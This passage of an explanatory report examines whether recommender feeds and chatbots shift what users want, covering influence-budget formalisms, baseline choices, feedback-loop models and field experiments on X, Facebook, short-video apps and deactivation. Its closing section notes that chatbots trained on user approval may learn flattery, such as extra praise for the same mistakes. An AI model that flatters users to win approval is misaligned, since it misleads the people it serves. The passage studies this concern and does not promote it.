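$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \leq B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t$$

Here B is a cumulative influence budget and δ_max is a cap that applies at every step.

Suppose the man's interest in crash videos, on a scale from 0 to 1, would stay at 0.2 under the baseline. The budget is 1, the cap is 0.3 and each step is a day. If the feed raises his interest to 0.4 for four days and then lets it fall back, it uses 0.8 of the budget and stays within both limits. If it raises his interest to 0.3 for good, it uses 0.1 every day and exceeds the budget on day 11. The amount of budget used therefore depends on both the size of a change and how long it lasts. This makes sense for a bad habit, but a lasting love of Portuguese radio would use up the budget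 in the same way.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula measures the total distance from the baseline. It gives the same result for an overnight jump to 0.5 as for a gradual rise to 0.5 over several months. Limiting speed would require comparing each day's preferences with the previous day's.

The formula also compares averages. If a policy is equally likely to make the man much more or much less interested in crash videos, the two effects can cancel out, and the policy may seem to have no influence.

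The budget is one of five constraints in the proposal. Another requires users to endorse how things went, judged by their preferences at the end. Alice would endorse it, so that constraint would not protect her and the budget would have to. Kanwal and Tran describe their formalism as a starting point, and they do not test it or suggest values for B and δ_max.

### When change is the purpose

People go to teachers and therapists to change, so a limit on influence must leave room for this. If the baseline is having no tutor, a Portuguese tutor gets closer to the limit the more it succeeds. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor, which would let the chatbot change the woman about as much as a person would. However, the limit applies to any difference from the baseline, good or bad. If human tutors tend to bore their students, a chatbot that keeps her interested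 could exceed the limit, while one that bores her would stay within it.

Therapy is a harder case, because a penalty tied to initial preferences would discourage a chatbot from questioning unhealthy patterns of thought that a patient like Charlie initially approves of. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing an intervention with no intervention is inadequate for problems such as addiction, where intervening may preserve a person's agency.

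One answer is to exempt changes that users ask for. The woman set out to learn Portuguese, and a patient may ask for help with anxiety, but the man never asked his feed to change his taste. This exemption would cover much of teaching and therapy while still restricting feeds. But people cannot foresee everything that will follow from their request. A patient who becomes less anxious might also decide to leave a marriage, and it is unclear whether the original request covers that.

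Another answer is to look at how the change happens. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI systems should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and may need to ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition among the possible causes. Under a budget, a change that comes from learning counts the same as one that comes from drift. A better rule might limit drift strictly and learning hardly at all, but designers would then have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. The fourth view was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that judgement.

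Limits are easiest to defend when nobody asked for the change in preferences and the user would lose little if it were prevented. A feed can show the man videos he enjoys without making him want many more of them.

### What to compare the system with

All these limits need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a system passes. Suppose that after a year with the feed, the man's interest in crash videos is 0.55. It would have been 0.2 with no feed, 0.35 with a random feed and 0.5 with a chronological one. The feed's influence is then 0.35, 0.2 or 0.05, depending on the baseline. If the cap is 0.3, the feed fails only when the baseline is no feed.

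Researchers have used all three baselines, and each measures a different effect. Comparing the man's feed with no feed shows how the whole product affects him, including the effects of his friends' posts. Comparing it with a chronological feed isolates the effect of ranking.

Carroll and colleagues (2022) start from an ideal baseline, a user who could take in all the available content and fully control how their own preferences developed. No such user exists, so the researchers substitute random recommendations, which at least remove the recommender's control. But random recommendations also influence people, and they show more of whatever publishers produce most.

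For chatbots, it is often unclear what would count as inaction. If the widower asks his companion chatbot whether to go to his card game, encouragement, a balanced list of reasons and a refusal to answer could all affect what he does. Even in a toy example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues had to define inaction, and they called their choice, showing ordinary news, somewhat arbitrary.

A company could also choose a baseline that suits it, such as the previous version of its own product. If each new version moves users' preferences by only 0.05 compared with the last, every release looks harmless, but ten releases can move them by 0.5. Using the original version as the baseline would prevent this, but the company would have to keep some users on that version for years.

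## Do recommender systems change what people want?

Limits on influence matter much less if feeds only reveal tastes that people already have. In that case, the man would have liked crash videos anyway. But if the feed gave him that taste, his later clicks partly reflect the feed's effect on him, so they are weaker evidence that it serves him.

A feed can change a person's exposure (what they see), behaviour (what they click, watch and follow), taste (what they would choose if they had the same options as before) or beliefs (including political attitudes). These can change separately. If a feed stops offering travel clips, a person will watch fewer of them even if they like them as much as ever. Large experiments have measured exposure, behaviour and political attitudes, but they have rarely measured taste.

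### Models of runaway interest

The early work on this question was theoretical. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in item a at time t by a number μ_t(a), which is positive if the user is interested and negative if not. In their simulations, an interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, and an interest of 1 gives about 73%. Each time the system shows the item, the user's interest changes:

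$$\mu_{t+1}(a) = \begin{cases} \mu_t(a) + \delta(a) & \text{if the user clicks} \\ \mu_t(a) - \delta(a) & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

Here δ(a) is how strongly the item affects interest. If δ is 0.01 and interest is 1, the expected change is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about +0.005, and at an interest of −1 it is about −0.005. Interest near zero wanders at random until it is far enough to one side for this drift to carry it further. If δ is negative, people tire of the item and interest drifts back towards zero.

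A user's interest is strongly degenerate if, with probability 1,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert_2 = \infty$$

where the quantity between the bars is the square root of the summed squared changes in interest across all items. The user's interests then move away from where they started without limit and do not come back. In weak degeneration, they keep reaching new extremes but may return in between.

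Jiang and colleagues prove that if the system keeps showing an item forever, weak degeneration follows under mild conditions. There must be a level of interest above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneration also requires that interest can change only by a limited amount at each step, and that the average outward push doesn't fade at the extremes.

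These conditions concern the user more than the recommender. In a simpler version of the model, each time the user sees an item, their interest in it, μ, changes by kμ + b. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the item appears. Whether real tastes shift without limit therefore depends on how people respond to repetition, which can't be proved mathematically.

The recommender does affect the speed of degeneration. In simulations with 100 items, five shown at a time, interests moved fastest when the system always chose the items with the largest δ. A system that knew the user's current interests exactly came next, followed by two standard algorithms that learn from clicks while still trying unfamiliar items. Random recommendations were slowest. Better predictions therefore sped up degeneration.

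Adding a small amount of noise to the system with perfect knowledge could also speed up degeneration, because the system then found items with a stronger pull than the user's first favourites. More noise slowed degeneration again. The best remedies in the simulations were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items at a steady rate, so that the system did not have to keep recommending any item indefinitely.

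In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) at Harvard and Facebook then built a model closer to a working recommender. They objected that the earlier model treats items as unrelated, so that liking one crash video reveals nothing about whether a user will like the next. In their model, the system describes each user and item by a list of features and predicts a click from how well the two match. They assume that users like well-matched items slightly more than the system predicts, and badly matched items slightly less.

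With each round of feedback, the system therefore learns a more extreme profile of the user, and the user's interests remain slightly more extreme than that profile. Kalimeris and colleagues call this preference amplification. They prove that, if the items are varied enough, the user's interests and the system's profile can stop changing only at complete indifference, and that any departure from indifference grows. In simulations, the interests of more easily influenced users diverged faster. When a user was drawn to a rare kind of content, the system recommended it more and more, even if it made up only 0.1% of the items.

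They also tested a remedy on Facebook's video recommendations. They selected people for whom over 25% of the videos they saw in a week probably contained borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed. For half of these people, they cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth. Over three weeks, with 37,000 people in each group, the treated group saw less and less of this content, and its interaction with content of all kinds rose by up to 2%. Perhaps some of these people had been getting more borderline videos than they wanted. But lowering the scores reduces exposure directly, so the test doesn't show that repeated exposure had changed anyone's taste.

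Both papers assume that exposure changes taste and work out the consequences. Later researchers tried to estimate the change. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used a model to predict preference shifts and penalise them. It predicted the shifts almost as accurately as a model that knew the true rule for how preferences changed, though the users were again simulated. More recent field experiments have involved real users, whose tastes do not follow a known rule.

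### Two topics over twenty rounds

An invented example shows why ordinary platform data cannot settle whether recommender systems change what people want. A user has a 0.52 chance of clicking on a cookery video and a 0.48 chance of clicking on a chess video. The feed always shows the topic with the higher chance. Each time it shows a topic, the chance for that topic rises by 0.01 and the chance for the other falls by 0.005. After 20 rounds, the chances are 0.72 for cookery and 0.38 for chess, and the gap between them has grown from 0.04 to 0.34.

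A second user's chance of clicking on cookery is 0.615 in every round. Both users average 12.3 clicks over the 20 rounds. The first user's average rises from 5.65 clicks in the first ten rounds to 6.65 in the last ten, but a difference of one click could easily be luck. Neither log contains anything about chess, because the feed never showed it.

By pooling data from thousands of users, researchers could detect the rise in clicks on cookery videos. But clicks could also rise because the feed got better at picking those videos or because cookery became fashionable, so they still couldn't tell from the log whether the feed had changed anyone's taste.

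An operator can test whether exposure changes taste by giving a randomly chosen half of users a mixed feed, with ten showings of each topic. Under the same rule, the first user would end at 0.57 for cookery and 0.53 for chess on this feed. The operator then shows everyone the same random mix of videos for a short period. If exposure changes taste, people from the ordinary feed will click on cookery more often than people from the mixed feed, and on chess less often. If tastes are fixed, the two groups will respond alike. The mixed feed influences people too, so the test compares the effects of two feeds and doesn't show what people's tastes would have been without either.

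A difference between the groups could also mean that exposure taught people what they already liked. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) presents an economic model in which people infer their own preferences from what they have consumed. They learn most when they try one good at a time, because they can tell which good they enjoyed. Bundles can preserve or even strengthen a mistaken impression. For example, someone who has only seen chess videos with an irritating host may think they dislike chess. If a different video corrects this, their choices change even though their underlying preference hasn't.

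### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The clearest field evidence that a feed can change people's views comes from X, formerly Twitter. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did not need the company's cooperation, because users in 2023 could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users and paid them to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

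Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The study therefore contained two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who began on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
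| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching off had no statistically significant effects. Switching on had no significant effect on party loyalty, hostility between parties or well-being, but all its other effects were significant.

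Gauthier and colleagues largely attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts by political activists and conservatives and far fewer by news organisations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, so their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never switched it on. People who switched the algorithm off kept the accounts they already followed, so much of the content they engaged with stayed the same.

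This result also complicates the use of a chronological feed as a baseline. A long-time user's chronological feed comes from accounts that the algorithm may have introduced, so comparing it with the algorithmic feed can miss the algorithm's earlier influence.

The explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ from the other participants in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how easily political posts persuade them. Most participants also reported their own compliance. The attitudes that changed were about current events, and they changed mainly among Republicans and independents, on one platform in one summer.

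The results suggest, but don't prove, that the algorithm changed people's tastes. Following an account is better evidence of taste than a click, because the user is asking for more of the same. But the algorithm may have introduced people to accounts they would have liked anyway.

### Experiments that found no change in attitudes

The best-known null results come from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of their usual ones. These users saw more political and untrustworthy content. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content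 fell by almost half. Users with chronological feeds still didn't differ significantly from the others in polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout.

This experiment only switched the algorithm off. If algorithms affect people mainly when they first encounter them, as the X results suggest, the experiment would have found little effect even if the algorithm had influenced users years earlier.

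*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment in the collaboration. For three months, the researchers gave lower rankings to posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. Among 23,377 participants, such posts made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably.

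The Facebook experiment could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. On X, switching the algorithm on shifted the main measures of political attitudes by between 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations. The Facebook experiment therefore could not have ruled out most effects of that size, although the two studies measured different attitudes.

In an experiment on Facebook, people who saw fewer like-minded posts for three months were more likely to engage with each one they saw. Their appetite for these posts apparently hadn't faded. However, the posts that still reached them despite being ranked lower may have been the most appealing ones.

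Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Across four studies, 8,883 participants watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage for 15 to 30 minutes. In three of the studies, they chose what to watch next from recommendations that were either balanced or slanted three to one towards the side of the video they had just seen. The slant changed which videos they watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their political attitudes. Attitudes may take months to change, much longer than these sessions lasted, and the researchers don't rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, vulnerable group.

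The null results also depend on the questions researchers ask. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* notes that broad questions about attitudes often show no effect where questions about specific experiences do. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* asked Twitter users how individual posts made them feel about their political allies and opponents. Compared with posts from a chronological feed, posts chosen by the engagement algorithm tended to make users feel better about their own side and worse about the other. These reactions may fade before the next survey.

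Experiments on individual users also don't measure what happens when an algorithm changes what people post. If angry posts get attention, people may write more of them, and users in both the treatment and control groups will read them.

### A sleep reminder that kept people watching

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how a large Chinese short-video platform tested reminders to go to sleep in 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The campaign ran for about a week, and the researchers analysed 100,000 treated users and 100,000 controls.

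The treated group used the app 14.75% more than the control group during those hours and 2.18% more overall. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign, while the increase in overall use lasted about six weeks. Only 18% of the treated group had received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

Recommendations also changed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in treated users' feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, and the share of book videos was 2.4% lower. Of 38 categories, those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the campaign gained the most.

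Luo and colleagues conclude that the reminders revealed existing demand for celebrity videos that the system had missed. The system had rarely shown these videos to some people, so it had little evidence that those people liked them. Responses to one boosted video then led the system to adjust the rest of the feed. On this account, the users' tastes stayed the same and the system's estimate of them improved.

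The pattern of effects gives this some support. The relative increase in celebrity content was largest for users who had a moderate amount of it in their feeds before the campaign, as one would expect if the system's predictions were least certain for those users. People didn't watch more livestreams, which a separate part of the app recommends, so they hadn't simply become fonder of the app.

But treated users also became more likely to watch the videos they were offered, in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better matching within categories. A stronger habit of watching at night could have a similar effect, and it might also shift the mix of categories if people watch different things at night than during the day. The experiment shows that a small change in exposure can alter behaviour and later recommendations for weeks. It did not measure taste separately from viewing,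 so the claim that tastes stayed fixed is an interpretation.

### Does following recommendations narrow what people choose?

Some researchers look for changes in taste by examining how varied people's choices are. Their results conflict, partly because they measure variety in different ways. The "diversity paradox" is the finding that recommendations can make each person's consumption more varied while making the population's less varied. For example, everyone might try the same few new songs.

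In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, comparing users at the end gave a different answer from following them over time. The results also depend heavily on how variety is measured. The simulations use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person has consumed every item in their history equally often and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. It ignores how many items there are, so someone who plays two artists ten times each scores 0, while someone who plays one artist ten times and ten others once each scores about 0.41 and counts as less varied despite having heard more artists.

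A recommender can affect the population's consumption very differently from an individual's. With one recommender and the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for all purchases together rose from 0.71 when simulated users ignored recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. Purchases became concentrated on a few popular products, even though individual users' consumption stayed about as even. In the music data, the same recommender made individual listening look more varied, mostly because users spread their plays more evenly over music they already listened to.

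The variety of items each user consumed also declined over time at every level of reliance on recommendations, including zero, so following recommendations cannot be the only cause. Simulated users who chose for themselves picked mostly popular items and things they had bought before, which could narrow their consumption without any recommender. Researchers who tracked only real people with a recommender could therefore attribute to it a decline that would have happened anyway.

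### How strong the evidence is

There is very strong evidence that recommender systems change what people see, because feeds choose what to show them and researchers have recorded the differences directly. There is also strong evidence that they change what people do. Randomised changes to feeds have altered how long people stay, what they watch and whom they follow, sometimes for weeks after the change ended.

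The evidence on political belief is mixed. The X experiment found modest effects on opinions about current issues, while the other experiments found no effects on broader attitudes. These results are compatible if feeds can change opinions about the news more easily than long-held loyalties. But feeds may be able to change those loyalties too, since Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which re-ranking hostile posts on X changed hostility between parties.

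The evidence on whether recommender systems change people's tastes is weak in both directions. Changes in what people watch or follow could reflect a new taste, an old one that they or the system had just discovered, or a different set of options. The null results on politics don't show that tastes are fixed, because someone could acquire a passion for crash videos without changing their mind about any political issue. It is reasonable to believe that feeds change some tastes, as many kinds of repeated experience do, but nobody has yet shown how much of what a typical user wants comes from the feed.

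### A study that could settle the question

A better study would start with new users, because a platform may already have influenced its existing ones. It would randomly assign them to one of three feeds for a year. The first would keep learning from their clicks, the second would stop learning after a week, and the third would choose videos at random. Comparing the first two feeds would isolate the effect of continued learning, and comparing the first and third would measure the total effect of personalisation.

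In every group, one video in fifty would come from the same randomly ordered test list. Clicks on these videos would show how tastes developed when the ranking algorithm didn't choose the topics. At the end of the year, and again three months later, everyone would choose from the same menu outside the app, without a personal history or followed accounts to guide them. A difference between groups that remained at the second test would be better evidence of changed taste than one that had disappeared, which would suggest a passing habit or boredom with familiar topics.

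To separate discovering tastes from changing them, half of each group would first sample every topic. If feeds mainly help people discover what they like, the people who had sampled everything should end up with similar tastes whichever feed they used. If their tastes still differed by feed, discovery would be a much less likely explanation.

Such a study would be large but feasible. If half of people would normally choose a certain topic from the menu, and each person made a single choice, the study would need about 9,800 people per group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a shift of two percentage points. Three feeds and two starting conditions make six groups, or roughly 59,000 people, fewer than a third of the number in the sleep-reminder analysis. Persuading a platform to leave some new users on a random feed for a year would be harder than reaching that sample size.

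## Does engagement with feeds match what users judge good for them?

A feed can serve people badly without changing their tastes. If a man has always been drawn to crash videos, a feed that detects this can show him exactly what he will watch, and he may still regret the nights he spent watching. To find out how common this is, researchers have compared what people do on social media with what they say they want, what they would pay to change and how they feel after they stop using it.

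### Which tweets people wanted to see

The most direct comparison is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, researchers collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed users both sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

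The algorithm favoured angry and hostile political tweets. Of the political tweets it selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, compared with 38%. The tweets it selected made readers angrier, though also slightly happier.

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), even though the algorithm greatly increases the time people spend on the platform. For political tweets, people preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations.

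There is some reason to doubt that people said no to more angry tweets, despite enjoying them, just because that was the respectable answer. When the researchers re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's own answers, the top ten contained less anger and hostility, but the hostility that disappeared was mainly aimed at the reader's own side. People kept the attacks on their opponents, which they would presumably have rejected too if they were only trying to look good. The re-ranked feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side, so a feed built on stated preferences could narrow what people hear. And people rated each tweet right after reading it, so their answers were far from informed and unhurried judgements.

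X has changed its ranking since then. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites weights from 2023 that counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company published new weights, which cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. The system now uses a model adapted from the language model Grok, but according to PPC Land it still ranks posts by predicted engagement. Outsiders cannot work out from the code what the feed now favours. The audit found 13 places where the code released in 2025 depends on models, lists or settings that X has kept private.

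X's algorithmic feed still favoured hostile posts in late 2024. In the weeks after that year's US election, Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X, each controlled by an AI agent with a fixed personality (*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, 2026). The algorithmic feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarising and political posts than the chronological feed did. But an experiment with AI agents cannot show whether real users want such posts, so the finding on stated preferences applies only to the 2023 system.

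### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested what people do when toxic posts are hidden. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their activity. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group, without notifying them. It hid anything an algorithm predicted about three in ten people would call toxic, which came to 7% of posts, comments and replies.

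Over the next six weeks, an index of the group's engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and people saw 27% fewer ads there. They spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. The toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Toxic posts therefore seem to create a separate feedback loop, in which reading more of them leads people to write more.

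Use fell when toxic posts were hidden, and there are two possible explanations. People could have benefited from the posts, so that hiding them made people worse off, and perhaps they went to Reddit to find similar ones. Or they could have disliked the posts but been unable to resist reading the replies. Because the drop in use fits both explanations, the researchers ran a second experiment with 4,120 people, some of whom saw more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, though they earned nothing by doing so.

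The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in a future task. People seemed to want more when one of the posts was hateful, which suggests that they found it unpleasant. A post with swearing made no difference to the amount they wanted, and they found it more entertaining than a similar post without swearing. Engagement and welfare may therefore diverge for hateful posts but not for crude ones. The evidence on hateful posts is only suggestive. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper's abstract in May 2026, they kept the results on engagement but left out the statement about welfare.

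Ranking is only one reason people engage with toxic posts, since some users apparently look for them when an algorithm stops promoting them. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with random posts in an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like app in India. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and use of the app fell by 35%, but people with the random feed shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. This doesn't show that the posts were good for them, because people can share things they would be better off without.

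### Time people would rather not spend

In March 2026, the Los Angeles case in which Zuckerberg had testified ended with Meta and Google found liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Economists count a product as addictive if using it today increases use later (habit formation) and people intend to cut down but don't (a self-control problem).

For *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

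To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% of people with the tool used it, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. People may tell a survey that they use their phones too much because it sounds responsible, so their willingness to pay for a tool that locks them out is stronger evidence that they want to cut back.

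Combining these results with a model of how people choose, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for 31% of use, or about 48 minutes a day. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self chooses this use against the reflective self's judgment. The estimated effect varies widely, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

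By the same estimate, though, people would still choose more than two-thirds of their use if they had perfect self-control. About 42% of participants had no wish to change how much they used their phones, and most thought that their phones made their lives better. The unwanted use costs each person about $4.62 over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across all American users, while estimates of what Americans gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. People can therefore be much better off with a product even if they use it more than they want to, though they may well regret the extra minutes that a new ranking algorithm adds.

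The researchers recruited participants through Facebook ads, and the average participant was 34, so the results may not apply to other users, especially children. They also may not apply to the platforms today, because short videos have since spread across them. The researchers guided participants through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect.

### What happens when people leave

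In a deactivation experiment, randomly chosen users stop using a product for a time, and researchers compare them with users who continue. The largest, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), took place before the 2020 US election. The researchers paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts. About a quarter had to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest for only the first week.

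At the end, people who had left Facebook for the whole period scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The average effect was equivalent to 3.8% of people going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times as much as leaving Facebook did.

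Smaller trials have tended to find larger, though still modest, effects. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) found an improvement of 0.09 after four weeks off Facebook, and the weighted average of seven earlier trials, including that one, was 0.11.

The effect can vary widely between people even when the average is small. An average gain of 0.06 could mean a tiny improvement for everyone, or a gain of 0.6 for one person in ten and none for the rest. Leaving Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, and the estimates for everyone else were less than half as large. People over 35 benefited most from leaving Facebook. These comparisons need confirmation because the researchers had not planned them in advance.

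The trials also measured the effect of leaving one platform, not of giving up social media altogether. People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. If Instagram and TikTok are equally bad for someone, swapping one for the other will show no effect.

Selection could bias the result in the other direction. The researchers accepted only people willing to leave for $25 a week, and fewer than 1% of those invited completed the study. Someone who runs a business through Facebook, or relies on it to keep in touch with distant family, would probably have refused, so the trials may have missed many of the people who benefit most.

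### Platforms that users would pay to be rid of

In all these trials, people left while nearly all their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would want to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under different conditions. The students knew their answers could determine whether they received a real offer. The table shows the average answers of current users.

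| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants to receive $55 | Wants to receive $47 |
| The student, while the researchers also ask the other participants on campus | Wants to receive $39 | Wants to receive $37 |
| All participants on campus, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Over four weeks, TikTok users would be $55 worse off if only they left and $24 better off if everyone left. Other people's use therefore makes someone who is off TikTok $79 worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist. Among Instagram users who wished it did not exist, 76% said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. The researchers found no such trap for a maps app, which only 5% of students wanted to live without.

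This kind of divergence doesn't depend on a lack of self-control. After careful thought, a student might correctly conclude that leaving Instagram while others stay would be worse, and open it every day for years. This weakens the argument that people can simply leave a platform that serves them badly. It also means that a company can increase use by making life worse for people who stay away. TikTok, for example, lets only people with an account see the comments on videos.

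The evidence that the trap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. TikTok was worse when measured by payments, with 60% of its users giving it a negative value, compared with 46% for Instagram. But when the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of Instagram users. By either measure, a large share of users were glad the platforms existed. Students may also fear missing out more than older people do. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the problem because they founded a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together.

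### Where use and benefit come apart

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) proposes a general explanation for these gaps: functional misalignment, a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour an algorithm optimises for and the human goals its predictions should serve. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system that learns from behaviour therefore learns mostly about those reactions. Feedback loops then amplify them, which can lead to polarisation or widespread envy across millions of users. On this account, more data and better predictions may make things worse, because the system is already good at optimising for the wrong thing.

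Lerman presents no new data, and the experiments support only part of the theory. The theory fits the findings on angry politics and hateful posts well. It fits less well with Twitter users' slight overall preference for the algorithm's choices, and it doesn't explain the students' trap, where people stay on the platform because of their considered judgement.

Moving away from engagement ranking doesn't automatically please users either. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Some moved constructive posts up the feed, and others added news or replaced political posts with posts meant to appeal to both parties. In a sample of 9,386 people, including a control group, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between parties. They increased time on X by 0.32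 minutes a day and reduced it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. But people reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being did not change detectably.

Engagement has proved least reliable as a guide to what people want when the content is political and hostile. In the Twitter audit, people rated the algorithm's political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed but its choices as a whole slightly higher, so they presumably preferred its non-political choices. For hobbies, jokes and music, engagement may be a fair guide to which item a person would rather see, though not to how long they should keep watching. Time spent is least reliable for the minority with severe self-control problems, for people who use a platform mainly because their friends do, and possibly for young women on Instagram.

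Short videos remain the largest gap in the evidence, especially for teenagers. A useful trial would randomly vary the ranking of a video feed and ask people the next morning which videos they were glad to have watched. If the videos that added the most minutes also got the best ratings, engagement would be a good guide for that feed. If videos watched later in the night got worse ratings, the operator would know roughly when to stop counting minutes as a success.

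In another trial, researchers could pay whole groups of friends to leave a platform together and compare them with people who leave alone. If those who left together felt much better than those who left alone, the existing deactivation experiments have underestimated how much the platforms harm their users. If they felt no better, the students were probably wrong about how much they would gain from a campus without TikTok.

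## What chatbots learn from user approval and engagement

Because a chatbot writes its own replies, training it on users' reactions can change those replies in any way that earns better reactions, including ways nobody planned. The woman learning Portuguese might get clearer explanations or more praise for the same mistakes.

### How reactions reach the model

Companies often train a reward model on people's ratings to predict human approval or use, then train another model with its scores. Typically, paid annotators see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer they pick, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

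A company can also train a chatbot on its users' behavior, counting a thumbs-up, a heart or another message within ten minutes as a success. These data cost almost nothing and come from the people the product is for. But unlike annotators, users have no guidelines, and they are often rating advice about their own lives.

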